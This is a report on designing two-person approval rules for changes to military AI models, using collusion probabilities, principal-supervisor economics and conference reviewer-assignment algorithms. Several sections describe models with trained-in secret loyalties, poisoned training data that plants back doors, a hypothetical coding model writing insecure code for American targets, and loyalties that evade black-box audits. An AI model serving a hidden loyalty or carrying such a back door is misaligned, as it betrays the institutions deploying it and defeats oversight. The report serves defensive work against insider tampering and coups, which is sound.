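# Pairing reviewers to resist collusion: random assignment, rotation and cross-agency approval for military AI models

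## Two-person rules, shared loyalties and the military model pipeline

A two-person rule requires two authorized people to take part in or consent to a sensitive action before it goes ahead. Banks use such rules to guard vaults, armed forces to guard nuclear and chemical weapons, and some computer administrators to control changes to important systems. Military organizations now use artificial intelligence (AI) models for work such as intelligence analysis, logistics and planning. Anyone who secretly alters one of those models can alter the behaviour of everything that runs on it. Requiring a second signature on each change can help prevent this, but only if the two signers would not collude to defeat the rule, which depends a good deal on how the organization chooses them.

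### What the rule requires

The official US definition of *two-person control*, in the glossary of the federal standards agency NIST, takes its wording from a Defense Department instruction. It requires at least two authorized people to keep the material under continuous surveillance and control, and each must be able to detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures in the task. A guard who watches a technician open a warhead but doesn't understand the work would not meet this requirement.

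Software changes need a looser version of the two-person rule, since the two people may never meet. The federal security control for this case, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, requires two authorized people to approve a privileged command before it executes. In a rule for AI models, the reviewers are the people who give these approvals, and a change to a model, its training data or its release cannot go ahead without them.

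Pedersen (2017) reduced the design of any two-person rule to three questions in *Two-Person Control*, a Sandia National Laboratories history that runs from Victorian bullion safes to missile silos. The questions are what threatens the asset, how to build the control around that threat, and how to know that the people who exercise the control are protecting their access from misuse. For nuclear weapons, the answers are fairly settled. The threats include theft, damage and unauthorized use, and the controls include split codes and zones that nobody may enter alone. To guard against misuse of access, the US Air Force admits only people who have passed a personnel reliability program, know the task, can spot a wrong or unlawful step, have had safety and security training, and are specifically assigned to the job.

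The answers are much less settled for software. The nearest thing to an AI pipeline in Pedersen's history is ISE-T, an experimental system that Potter, Bellovin and Nieh built for computer administrators. Two administrators each had to make the same change separately on cloned copies of the system, and ISE-T cancelled the change if the two versions differed. When the researchers asked test users to plant a back door (a hidden way in), ISE-T caught every attempt because no two users chose the same back door in the same place. That is a good result against people working alone, but as Pedersen noted, the system would not by itself stop administrators who collude, since they could agree on the back door beforehand.

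Every version of the two-person rule assumes that the second person would notice a bad action and refuse to go along with it. Training can teach reviewers to notice bad actions, but it is harder to ensure that they refuse. Background checks help only partly, because they can reveal debts, drug use or a criminal record, but a reviewer with none of these may still approve a bad action if the wrong person asks.

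### Three ways to choose the pair

A pairing rule determines which reviewers an organization assigns to a change together. Under **random assignment**, a lottery picks the reviewers. Neither they nor the submitter can control it, so someone planning a bad change cannot know in advance whom to win over.

**Rotation** moves reviewers to new partners, subjects or posts after a fixed or random period. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommends it in its guide to insider threats at nuclear facilities, arguing that long friendship makes pairs complacent. The federal guidance on dual authorization suggests rotating duties to reduce the risk of collusion.

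**Cross-organization approval** requires reviewers from different services, agencies, companies or branches of government. Casinos use a modest version of this when staff count the money, with people from unrelated organizations watching. According to Pedersen, these observers often include a cashier and a member of the state's gaming commission.

### Four ways a pair fails

The threat is a faction, a group inside the state or its contractors that acts together for its own ends against the lawful chain of command or the constitution. A captured pair is two reviewers who will both approve a change the faction wants. A faction can get one in at least four ways, and pairing rules work better against some than others.

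Two reviewers may share a loyalty because both belong to the faction or sympathize with it. Nobody has to pay or threaten them, so there may be nothing unusual in their finances. Random assignment helps if the faction is a minority of the pool, and cross-organization approval helps if its members are concentrated in one service or company. Neither helps much if the faction decides who enters the pool.

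Pairing rules probably help most against reviewers who collude for private gain. These reviewers share no common cause, but each expects money or a better career from the deal. They have to find each other, trust each other and keep quiet afterwards. Drawing the pair at random shortly before the review makes it hard to predict who the partner will be, and rotation limits the time they have to build trust.

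Attackers can coerce both reviewers at once. In Belfast in 2004, robbers took two bank officials' families hostage and made the officials open the vault with their own keys. Pedersen, who recounts the case, found no historical practice aimed at coercion this extreme. Choosing reviewers at random and keeping the choice secret until the last moment would give attackers less time to find the reviewers' families, but it would not help against someone able to threaten every potential reviewer.

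An official who can order, promote or dismiss both reviewers can pressure either of them. The IAEA points out that insiders may have authority over other employees, can use it to support malicious acts, and may sit at any level of an organization, including the top. Drawing reviewers at random or rotating them within one chain of command does not remove this pressure, because every possible pair answers to the same superior. Only pairing reviewers with separate superiors addresses the problem, and only up to the level where their chains of command meet. In the United States, for instance, the armed services and the civilian agencies of the executive branch all answer to the president.

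### From training data to a deployed model

A model pipeline is the series of steps that produce and change a deployed AI model. Suppose an army wants a model that summarizes intelligence reports and drafts supply plans. The steps below describe large AI models in general, and a particular military pipeline may divide them differently.

The work starts with data selection. Engineers gather a very large body of text and code, much of it from the public internet, and the army might add its own reports and manuals. The model learns its behaviour from this material rather than from rules written by a programmer, so the choice of data partly determines how it behaves. Even a small amount of malicious data can be enough to compromise a model. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic researchers needed only 250 malicious documents to plant a back door in models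 with up to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Reviewers should approve both the choice of sources and any change to the filters that screen them, because a reviewer who checks only the list of sources would miss someone who had quietly loosened a filter.

**Training** is the next stage. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from the whole body of data. In post-training, engineers use a smaller set of examples to teach it to follow instructions, refuse some requests and do the army's tasks. Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights. Banerjee and Aarne rank poisoning pre-training and post-training data as the main routes of attack. The points for approval are the training code, the post-training examples and the start of the training run.

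In **evaluation**, testers check whether the model is competent and whether it does anything it should not. Somebody has to approve the choice of tests, any waiver for a failed test, and the finding that the model passed. Testers may also miss a bad change that got past the reviewers of data and training. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small models to favour a particular politician under narrow conditions, and audits of the models' behaviour rarely detected it.

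**Release** puts a specific file of weights onto military networks, along with standing instructions and permissions that set what the model may read, which tools or weapons it may operate, and whose orders it follows. Reviewers need to approve all of these and confirm that the army installs the same file the testers examined. Otherwise, an insider could swap the file after an honest evaluation.

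**Updates** follow for as long as the model stays in service. New data, retraining or revised instructions can each reopen any earlier step, often under time pressure. Under the federal guidance on dual authorization, organizations should consider the risk of waiting for two approvals when safety demands an immediate response. That is reasonable, but a faction would look for an emergency bypass first, so its use needs a separate review.

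Two further approvals, outside the sequence, govern who may join the pool of reviewers and who may change the software that enforces the two-approval requirement. Anyone who controls either can bypass all the others.

### How far one approval reaches

If two people guarding a warhead are corrupted, the weapons within their reach are at risk. A model is different because every installation is a copy of the same weights. If two reviewers approve a poisoned version, every system that receives it has the same flaw, and no accomplices are needed at the bases or ships where it runs. Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that an entire AI workforce could derive from just a few compromised systems.

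The damage can also spread to software that contains no copy of the model. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical case in which foreign intelligence officers compromise a widely used coding model so that it writes subtly insecure code when it recognizes American software. When the developer finds out nine months later, every system updated with the model's help is suspect. Models that help build their successors could also pass a hidden flaw on to them.

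Separate contracts do not necessarily limit the damage, because many of them can use the same few suppliers' models. Banerjee and Aarne cite a count showing that the US Defense Department's AI contracts rose from 254 to 657 in the year to August 2023. A faction also would not need to capture everything. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when those battalions could keep other forces from intervening.

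A conventional coup needs the cooperation of soldiers, each of whom can refuse. If machines replace some of those soldiers, the chance to refuse moves to the people who decide how the machines behave. A handful of reviewers then provides part of the protection that used to come from thousands of soldiers who could refuse, so it is worth choosing those reviewers carefully.

### Factional capture and secret loyalty

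Factional capture here means that a faction gains enough control over the approvals to shape the model for its own ends. The Forethought report is the fullest account of how that might lead to a seizure of power. According to the report, the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and a coup could happen even in an established democracy. The report names three sources of risk: AI systems openly loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access by a few people to the most powerful capabilities. Pairing rules mainly address the first two.

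A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, trained into a model, to serve a person or group. The model seems to work for the institution that deploys it, much as a human spy would. Forethought considers an executive at a leading AI project the most likely beneficiary, though a government official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary could also be behind it. In Forethought's central scenario, a chief executive replaces human staff with obedient AI systems, then orders those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation passes the loyalty to the next, until one of them runs military equipment. Because the tampering happens long before the military buys anything, a two-person rule that starts at procurement would come too late to prevent it.

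All this assumes AI far more capable than what existed when the report came out in April 2025. Forethought conceded that putting a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing would have been very difficult then, because it took a lot of technical work. As AI takes over that work, fewer people are in a position to notice. This is already happening in places. Banerjee and Aarne report that the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code had AI write all of his code contributions in December 2025. Formal approval by people matters more when fewer people would otherwise see the change.

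Open loyalty to a leader poses a different problem, and arguably a worse one for a two-person rule. Forethought imagines a head of state who insists, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey his orders. Engineers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance for when the two conflict. Two honest reviewers might well approve that. Under the official definition of two-person control, their job is to detect *unauthorized* procedures, and the head of state has authorized this one. Even a well-chosen pair has little basis to object unless the rule also tells reviewers what no superior may authorize.

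Which pairing rule is worth having therefore depends largely on the answer to Pedersen's question about the threat. Banerjee and Aarne list nation-states and insiders as threat actors, alongside terrorists and misaligned AI agents. Random assignment works well against a foreign service with a few recruits scattered through a large staff. It is weak against the leaders who worry Forethought, because both reviewers often report to them. It may still help, since Forethought argues that many potential usurpers are opportunists who would act only if an easy chance came along, and a leader who needs the cooperation of two strangers, either of whom might talk, does not have an easy chance.

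### The evidence available

There is almost no direct evidence from military AI. No military organization seems to have published a trial that tried different pairing rules on model changes and counted how many bad changes got through. Older uses of the two-person rule provide less evidence than one might expect. Pedersen found no sign that any of the industries in the review had formally asked whether two-person control was adequate to the threats they faced, and observed that nobody can count the insider crimes the rule has prevented. The IAEA says it is challenging to develop enough scenarios for testing defences against collusion, because insiders with different access, authority and knowledge can combine in many ways.

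The remaining evidence is indirect. Probability and incentive theory can show how the odds of a captured pair depend on the size of the faction and the way reviewers are drawn, but only under assumptions that need defending. Algorithms for assigning reviewers at academic conferences deal with real collusion, though only papers and careers are at stake. Laboratory experiments and field studies test how people behave when others choose or change their partners, mostly in settings far from the armed forces. Nuclear custody and the histories of colluding pairs involve stakes closer to those of military AI but offer few cases. Data on coups cover real factions in real armies, but they concern military units rather than reviewers in an AI pipeline. Constitutional law determines how far one branch of government may give another a veto over military decisions, whatever the other evidence recommends.

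## Theory: the odds of a captured pair and the incentives to collude

Suppose a defence ministry keeps a pool of 60 reviewers for changes to its models, with 20 in the army, 20 in a civilian intelligence agency and 20 in a government laboratory. Twelve belong to a faction and will approve whatever it wants. The other 48 will refuse, and nobody outside the faction can tell who is who. The example simplifies how factions behave and ignores reviewers' mistakes, but it is enough to show how much the pairing rule matters.

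### The odds under each rule

If the faction can pick the reviewers, it picks two of its own members and capture is certain.

With a random draw from all 60 reviewers, the first has a 12 in 60 chance of being a faction member. If so, 11 members remain among the other 59 people, so the chance of a captured pair is (12×11)/(60×59), or about 3.7%. This chance grows roughly with the square of the faction's size. A faction of 6 would capture fewer than 1% of pairs, and a faction of 24 nearly 16%. The faction would need 43 of the 60 reviewers for an even chance of capturing a single draw, but only the two selected reviewers if it knew the pair in advance.

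When reviewers are drawn from only part of the pool, the chance of a captured pair depends on where the faction's members work. Suppose all 12 are among the army's 20 reviewers, and the army reviews its own changes. The chance is then (12×11)/(20×19), about 35%. Requiring the two reviewers to come from different organizations reduces it to zero, because at least one of them then comes from an organization with no faction members.

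If the same 12 people are spread evenly, four to each organization, the different-organizations rule gives (4/20)×(4/20), or 4%. This is slightly worse than the open draw, because about a third of open-draw pairs come from a single organization, where a faction member has only three fellow members among 19 colleagues. The difference is trivial, but the rule provides no protection against this faction.

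Most real cases would fall in between. If the lottery first picks two of the three organizations and then one reviewer from each, a faction split 10/1/1 captures 1.75% of pairs, and one split 8/2/2 captures 3%. So separation helps only where loyalty follows organizational lines, as it might in a clique of officers, and does little against a political movement with followers everywhere. Drawing the organizations at random is also safer than fixing them. If the faction has six members in each of two organizations and the rule always pairs those two, the chance of capture is 9%.

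### Loyalties that go together

A more general formula covers cases where the two reviewers' loyalties are linked for any reason. Let *p* be the chance that a given reviewer serves the faction, and let ρ be the correlation between the two reviewers' loyalties. Then

P(both) = p² + ρp(1−p).

The two reviewers' loyalties are independent when ρ is 0 and always match when ρ is 1. If *p* is 0.2, the chance of a captured pair is 4% for ρ = 0, 12% for ρ = 0.5 and 20% for ρ = 1, which is the same as the chance of capture with a single reviewer.

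The example already contains a correlation of nearly 0.5. If all 12 faction members are in the army again and each organization reviews its own changes, the chance of a captured pair, averaged over the three organizations, is 11.6%, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.47. The people are the same as before, and only a fifth of them are disloyal, so the pairing rule alone has tripled the risk.

The formula can also be used to roughly compare vetting reviewers with pairing them well. With *p* = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, the risk is 12%. Background checks that halved the number of disloyal reviewers would lower it to 5.5%, while a pairing rule that removed the correlation would lower it to 4% without removing anybody. However, nobody can measure ρ for a hidden faction, so any organization using the formula would have to guess at a range.

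When both reviewers answer to the same superior, the pair can be captured through that official, however the reviewers are chosen. Let *c* be the chance that the superior belongs to the faction and can make both comply. The total risk is then *c* plus (1−*c*) times the risk of a captured pair from other causes. If *c* is 5% and the risk from the open draw is 3.7%, the total is about 8.5%. Even a perfect lottery, which removed every other risk, would leave 5%. Reducing the risk further requires separate superiors, or rules that make it hard to punish a reviewer who refuses to comply. The official who runs the lottery poses the same problem, since anyone who can rig the draw can pick the pair.

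### Trying again after a refusal

All these odds are for one draw. If a refusal has no consequences for the faction, it can resubmit the change until it draws a captured pair. At 4% a draw, the chance of at least one captured pair in 20 tries is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56%. The chance reaches 50% at 17 tries.

Refusals therefore have to be recorded and carry over to resubmissions. The simplest way is to send a revised change back to the person who refused it, and let nobody else approve it until that person is satisfied. The odds then stay at 4% however often the faction tries. The drawback is that the faction now knows whom to bribe or threaten.

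Alternatively, the ministry could draw a new pair each time, show them the earlier refusal, and have an outside office investigate it. Suppose each refusal gives investigators a one-in-five chance of uncovering the scheme. The faction's chance of ever getting the change through is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.96×0.2), or about 17%, even with unlimited attempts. That is still much higher than 4%, so the investigators would need a better chance of uncovering the scheme, or the ministry would need to combine the two methods.

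Either method fails if the faction can disguise a resubmission as something new, for instance by splitting the change in two or having a different engineer submit it. The record should therefore track the substance of the change, such as the data source or the behaviour it affects. Even then, a faction with 20 different harmful changes can submit each one and get 20 draws of a reviewer pair.

### Blocking sound changes

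When every reviewer must consent, one faction member is enough to stop a change. A faction could use this veto to keep out a security fix or to delay the removal of a back door it had planted. In the open draw, at least one faction member sits on 1 − (48×47)/(60×59) of pairs, or about 36%. Adding a third reviewer makes capture much rarer but blocking more common. The table shows the odds for an open draw from the same pool.

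| Rule | Faction can force approval | Faction can block |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 20% |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | 3.7% | 36% |
| Three reviewers, all must approve | 0.6% | 49% |
| Three reviewers, any two must approve | 9.9% | 9.9% |

The different-organizations rule has a drawback here too. If all 12 faction members are in the army, the rule prevents any pair from being captured, but 40% of pairs include a faction member. This is because the army supplies a reviewer for two-thirds of pairs, and 12 of its 20 reviewers belong to the faction.

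The natural remedy for malicious blocking is an appeal to a fresh pair, but an appeal also gives a submitter another chance, without penalty, to draw a captured pair. A ministry could require written reasons for each refusal and have a separate panel judge them, so a blocker would at least have to invent a technical objection that others can check.

Honest reviewers also block good changes by mistake. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz derived formulas for how often this happens, which Laffont (2000) reproduced in *Multiregulation and Development*. Suppose each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of good changes and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones, and that their errors are independent. If both must approve, 81% of good changes and 1% of bad ones get through. If either can approve alone, the figures are 99% and 19%.

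With equal error rates like these, requiring both approvals is better exactly when the expected harm from bad submissions outweighs the expected benefit from good ones. If one submission in 1,000 is bad, a bad change has to do more than 999 times as much harm as a good change does good. It is easy to believe that a poisoned model running on every ship and base would do that much harm, but harder to believe it of a corrected typo in a supply model's instructions, so a ministry might reasonably let one person approve such corrections. Laffont similarly favoured joint approval for questions that can threaten society, such as public health and security. He also noted that joint approval quickly loses its value as the reviewers get worse.

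### Why supervisors side with the people they supervise

The arithmetic so far takes each reviewer's loyalty as given. Economists who study collusion usually assume instead that everyone is self-interested and that two people will collude if a deal would leave both better off.

The standard model comes from Tirole (1985), *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a working paper published in a journal in 1986. In the model, a principal wants work done, an agent does it, and a supervisor watches the agent for the principal. In one of Tirole's examples, a production engineer samples a worker's output and reports how many pieces are faulty. The principal cannot see the true quality, and the engineer can forge evidence to understate the faults.

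If the principal can see every payment among the three, it can solve the problem by paying the engineer a flat wage, which removes any reason to lie, and basing the worker's pay on the engineer's report. This fails if the engineer and the worker can trade favours in secret, because the worker gains from a clean report and can share the gain with the engineer. In this example, the principal can then learn nothing, however much it pays, and would do better not to hire an engineer.

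Tirole presented that as an extreme case. If the principal eventually sees a result that depends on the true quality, it can tie the supervisor's pay to that result and recover some of the lost information. But model reviewers may be close to the extreme case, because a model with a back door that nobody has triggered yet looks just like a model without one.

The secret favours do not have to be money, and Tirole expected that they mostly would not be. He cited the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers and told management little. Tirole also argued that long relationships help people enforce such deals, and that this explains why organizations use consultants and mobile corps of civil servants. His argument supports rotation in theory, and it applies to relationships between reviewers and submitters as much as to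 those between reviewers. Randomly pairing reviewers who are strangers to each other does little good if both have been friendly with the same engineer for ten years.

### Setting reviewers against each other

Tirole's model has a single supervisor. *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) adds a choice between two kinds of supervisor. In its model, shareholders use auditors to report on a manager who has private information. Internal auditors cost nothing but may collude with the manager, while external auditors cost money but never collude. The best contract may use internal auditors routinely and send in external ones at random. A heavier punishment for the manager also raises the bribe the manager is willing to pay, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent.

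This result appeals to a ministry because it need not pay for an outside review of every change. Its weak point is the assumption that outsiders never collude, since a ministry facing a faction would want to know whether they do.

Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) dropped that assumption in a later paper, *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*. They gave the principal two corruptible supervisors and asked whether each could keep the other honest. Both supervisors learn the agent's secret and hold evidence that would prove it. If their reports disagree, the principal rewards the one who told the truth and punishes the liar.

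Suppose the agent gains 100 from keeping the secret, so it can pay each supervisor at most 50, and the principal sets both the reward and the punishment at 60. If one supervisor tells the truth, the other gets 0 for telling the truth and 50 − 60 = −10 for lying. If one supervisor lies, the other gets 60 for exposing the lie and 50 for joining in. Each supervisor therefore does better by telling the truth, whatever the other does, so both tell it and the principal never has to pay the reward.

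Kofman and Lawarrée acknowledged that their scheme could fail if the two supervisors can communicate, and that collusion becomes more likely if the same two meet repeatedly. They thought it reasonable to assume no communication when the principal has a very large pool of supervisors to choose from, which is roughly the argument for a lottery. Their model also assumes that no one is framed, but real reviewers who earn a reward for exposing a bad approval might invent a fault, and a faction could use the scheme to get honest reviewers punished.

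The result is also difficult to apply to model changes because the truth-teller needs proof. Two honest engineers can easily disagree about whether a batch of training data is suspicious. If the ministry punishes everyone who approves a change that a partner refuses, reviewers will learn to refuse whenever they are in doubt.

Two full reviews are expensive, so the 1996 paper also considers a principal who sends one supervisor first and a second only some of the time. If supervisors always know whether they are first or second, or never know, no punishment, however severe, can rule out collusion, because supervisors who all expect each other to take the bribe don't expect to be punished.

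The principal can fix this by telling the second supervisor "you are second" only some of the time. A supervisor who knows that a colleague has already taken a bribe can collect a sure reward for exposing it, so would demand a larger bribe than the agent can afford. The first supervisor therefore risks exposure by taking a bribe. Suppose the gain is again 100, and the principal sends a second supervisor half the time and tells that supervisor "you are second" in half of those cases. A reward of 90 and a punishment a little over 210 are then enough to deter collusion.

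In a review pipeline, two reviewers are easier to keep honest if they submit their verdicts at the same time, without seeing each other's, than if they sign in sequence. The paper's application was the US tax service, which cannot show tax returns to outside auditors. Secret military programmes may be similarly unable to use outside reviewers, so a second insider may be the best they can get.

### Separate regulators

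In the models above, each supervisor has the same information. In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, Laffont and Martimort (1999) considered a government that splits the job among regulators who monitor the same firm in different ways. They found that this can reduce each regulator's scope for harmful deals. Laffont and Mathieu Meleu later set out a worked version.

The players are a government, a firm and one or two regulators. The firm knows whether its costs are low or high, and a low-cost firm can profit by pretending its costs are high. Two separate checks each sometimes prove that the firm's costs are low and otherwise show nothing. A regulator who finds proof can hide it in return for a bribe, so the government has to offer a large enough reward for proof to make hiding it unattractive.

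If the bribe is worth 100 to a regulator and each of two checks independently catches a low-cost firm half the time, a single regulator running both checks will find proof 75% of the time. The government must pay 100 whenever that happens, or 75 on average. If a different regulator runs each check, one who finds proof must consider that the other may have found it too, in which case the firm is already exposed and will not pay. The bribe is then worth only 50 in expectation, so the government pays each regulator 50 half the time, for an average total of 50.

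The saving comes entirely from cases where both checks succeed. If the two regulators always found the same thing, neither could hide it alone, and the government could get honest reports without paying extra. Correlated evidence therefore makes a corruptible pair easier to control, whereas correlated loyalties make a pair more dangerous. This is a reason to show both reviewers the whole change and all the test results, although two people looking at the same evidence catch fewer honest mistakes than two people looking at different evidence.

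All of this depends on the regulators not colluding with each other, which Laffont called the major weakness of such arguments. In the worked version, each regulator has to decide whether to take a bribe before learning what the other found. If they could share their findings first, the government would have to pay 75, as it would with a single regulator. Laffont answered that the government can limit what the regulators know about each other, which makes collusion harder but also weakens the case for separation. He also warned against letting two bodies supervise each other, because each can then easily repay the other's favours. A rule that the army and the agency review each other's changes would have this flaw.

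Laffont also compared countries with strong and weak institutions. Separating regulators tends to be more valuable where corruption is easy, but separated regulators are also most likely to collude there. A state with a serious faction problem would face the same dilemma. In a later model, Hemsley (2016), in *Corruption and optimal regulation under common agency*, found it best to separate corruptible regulators when the projects they oversee are large.

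### Reviewers who need no bribe

These models poorly describe a faction united by belief. Its members want the change for its own sake, so the ministry has no bribe to outbid. A reward for exposing a fellow member may look to them like a bribe for betrayal. Two believers who recognize each other also lack the mutual suspicion that the prisoner's dilemma depends on.

Some of the logic still holds if believers cannot recognize each other. Let *v* be what the change is worth to a believer and *P* the punishment for approving a bad change that the partner exposes. In the open draw, a believer's partner is one of 11 fellow members or one of 48 others. Approving is worthwhile only if 11*v* is greater than 48*P*, so a punishment of about 23% of *v* is enough to deter it. If the faction is all in the army and the army reviews its own changes, the odds are 11 to 8, and the punishment has to be almost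 1.4 times *v*. A wide draw therefore lowers the faction's chance of getting a captured pair and also makes each member less willing to risk approving a bad change.

This works only if the ministry hides each reviewer's partner until both verdicts are in. If members know who their partners are, they will approve when paired together and refuse when paired with anyone else, and the ministry will never catch one. The chance of capture then returns to 3.7%. The argument also fails for a member who is willing to go to prison for the cause, or whose leaders expect to be in power before any trial.

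So the economics of side payments is a reasonable guide to reviewers who are greedy, ambitious or accommodating, but a poor one to reviewers committed to a faction's cause. For committed members, the correlation formula is more useful, as are measures that keep them out of the reviewer pool. Many factions would contain both kinds of people. A core of believers may well need a technician who only wants a promotion, and incentives could work on that technician.

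Capture can also happen without belief or bribery, when a regulator relies on information from the firm it regulates. *A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010) describes a regulator who must spend effort producing information for the government. The firm offers its own, less accurate information for free. If the regulator uses it, the regulator saves effort and the firm keeps more of its profits, without the two making a deal. One of the paper's examples is the US workplace safety agency OSHA, which relied on industry consultants' estimate that a 1974 rule on vinyl chloride would cost $1 billion. The actual cost was between $228 million and $278 million.

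The equivalent in a model pipeline is a reviewer who approves a change after reading the submitter's own test report. Both reviewers can do this without speaking to each other, sympathizing with the faction or knowing that it exists. None of the three pairing rules would help much, since a lottery only changes which busy person reads the report. The reviewers need the time and equipment to run their own tests. Agrell and Gautier pointed out that a government may tolerate soft capture because fixing it means paying the regulator more.

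### When more guards mean less security

Using more than two reviewers may not improve security. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at US nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued against assuming this would help, because extra guards can make a site less secure through common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

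Common-mode error means that an added safeguard can cause the whole system to fail. A guard has keys, weapons and knowledge of the defences, so each new guard is also a potential insider threat, as Indira Gandhi's murder by two of her own bodyguards showed. If one guard in 100 is a thief and a thief can act alone, a site with two guards has about a 2% chance of employing a thief, and a site with ten guards has nearly a 10% chance. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry. Determining whether guards stole more often than other employees would also require knowing what share of the staff were guards.

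The effect of adding reviewers depends on what one reviewer can do alone. If everyone must approve a change, an extra disloyal reviewer cannot push a bad one through, and larger groups are less likely to approve one. But that reviewer can still block good changes, leak the tests meant to catch back doors, or copy the model. A ministry can limit these risks by giving reviewers access only to the change under review, and only during the review.

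Social shirking, the tendency to make less effort when others share the job, could easily cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. Suppose a careful reviewer working alone misses 10% of bad changes. Two equally careful reviewers who make independent errors would together miss only 1%. But if each relies on the other and misses 40%, together they miss 16%, which is worse than one careful reviewer. The pair does better than one careful reviewer only if each misses less than about 32%.

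Overcompensation happens when people take more risks because they feel safer. Engineers who know that two reviewers will check their work may submit riskier changes, or commanders may trust the model with more dangerous tasks. If the reviewers are careful, extra submissions alone seem unlikely to cancel the benefit, since adding a second reviewer cuts missed bad changes tenfold and bad submissions would have to rise tenfold to offset that. Commanders' confidence is more worrying because it increases the damage from any bad change that gets through.

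The design researcher Don Norman endorsed Sagan's argument in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), adding that many attempts to improve safety and security, by experts and amateurs alike, weaken the systems instead. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) added guards to a computer simulation of a generic security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode error. Such a simulation can show that a mechanism is coherent, but not how often it occurs at real sites.

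Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist, published a commentary alongside Sagan's article, and the two later wrote the insider-threat guide together. They advise managers not to assume that adding guards automatically increases security. That advice still allows for a second reviewer, and perhaps a third, as long as somebody checks whether the existing ones are still reviewing carefully. One way to check is to slip known bad changes into the queue and count how many each reviewer catches.

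## Algorithms for random assignment, tested on conference peer review

The lottery in the previous section picked reviewers without regard to expertise. Some people know far more than others about a given change, so such a lottery will often pick reviewers who cannot spot a problem with it. Computer science conferences face the same difficulty, and some of their reviewers collude, so their methods are a useful test case.

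Many reviewers at these conferences also have their own papers under review, so they can trade favours. Organizers ask them to "bid" on the papers they would like to review, which lets them influence which ones they get. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) quotes an account of one computing community where investigators found committee members and authors colluding to bid on and push for each other's papers. Unlike armies, conferences publish their assignment methods, and researchers can rerun those methods on old data.

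### From expertise scores to a lottery

The usual method scores every reviewer-paper pair to predict how good a match it is. Software compares the paper's text with the reviewer's past publications and adjusts the score for the reviewer's bids. An optimizer then finds the assignment with the highest total score that gives each paper enough reviewers and no reviewer too many papers.

Without randomization, the same scores always produce the same assignment, so a reviewer who can inflate one score can often secure a particular paper. Jecmen and colleagues simulated a reviewer who bid for one target paper and against all the others. The reviewer with the eighth-best text match never got the paper without bidding, but was guaranteed to get it by bidding this way. Even the reviewer with the hundredth-best match had more than a one in four chance of getting it.

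Their remedy is to settle on probabilities before settling on people. Organizers cap the chance that any one reviewer gets any one paper, say at 50%. Let *S* be a reviewer's score for a paper and *F* the probability of that match. A linear program, a standard way to maximize a total within fixed limits, then chooses every *F* to maximize

the sum of *S* × *F* over all reviewers and papers.

No probability *F* may exceed the cap. The probabilities for each paper must add up to the number of reviewers it needs, and those for each reviewer must add up to no more than that person's maximum load.

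The last step turns these probabilities into an assignment. The algorithm decides matches together, because deciding each one separately would leave some papers with too many reviewers and others with none. It finds a loop of matches whose probabilities are still between 0 and 1, then alternately raises and lowers them by the same amount, which keeps the totals correct, until one reaches 0 or 1. It chooses at random which probabilities rise and which fall, with odds that keep each match's overall chance at the planned value, and repeats the process until every probability is 0 or 1. In the simplest case, where a paper needs one of two reviewers and each has a 50% chance, one rises to 1 as the other falls to 0.

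The cap holds however a reviewer bids. It also limits reviewers who seek a paper to get it rejected, the conference equivalent of malicious blocking. It does not stop reviewers from making a deal after the assignment, a problem Jecmen and colleagues left for later work.

### The price of unpredictability

The main test used data reconstructed from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), with 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers. A 50% cap kept 90.8% of the best possible total score. The loss was modest, presumably because most papers had several reviewers almost as suitable as the best ones.

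A specialized military team may have no such reserve. Suppose a change needs two reviewers and only four people are cleared to see it, with expertise scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4.

| Cap on each reviewer | Chance of selection, best to worst | Expected total expertise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.7 |
| 75% | 75%, 75%, 50%, 0% | 1.525 |
| 50% | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1.3 |

The 50% cap lowers the total by nearly a quarter here, compared with about 9% at ICLR. It is the lowest cap possible with four people, since their chances of being assigned have to add up to two. A 10% cap would require at least 20 qualified reviewers.

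The drop in total expertise may also understate what the ministry loses. Suppose each score is the chance that the reviewer notices a planted fault, and that the two reviewers' mistakes are independent. The best pair would miss 2% of faults and the worst pair 30%. If all six pairs are equally likely, the average is about 11%, so a 24% drop in total expertise means more than five times as many missed faults as with the best pair. Under the uncapped rule, however, a faction knows which two people to win over.

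If training improved the bottom two reviewers to 0.7, the expected total under the 50% cap would rise to 1.55 and the average miss rate would fall below 5%.

### Keeping associates apart

Capping each reviewer's chance of being assigned a paper does not limit how often two particular reviewers are assigned it together. Suppose a lottery picks two of four reviewers, each with a 50% chance. It could pick the top two together half the time and the bottom two the other half, or it could never pick the top two together. Both lotteries respect the cap, but if the top two are friends, the second gives much better protection against collusion.

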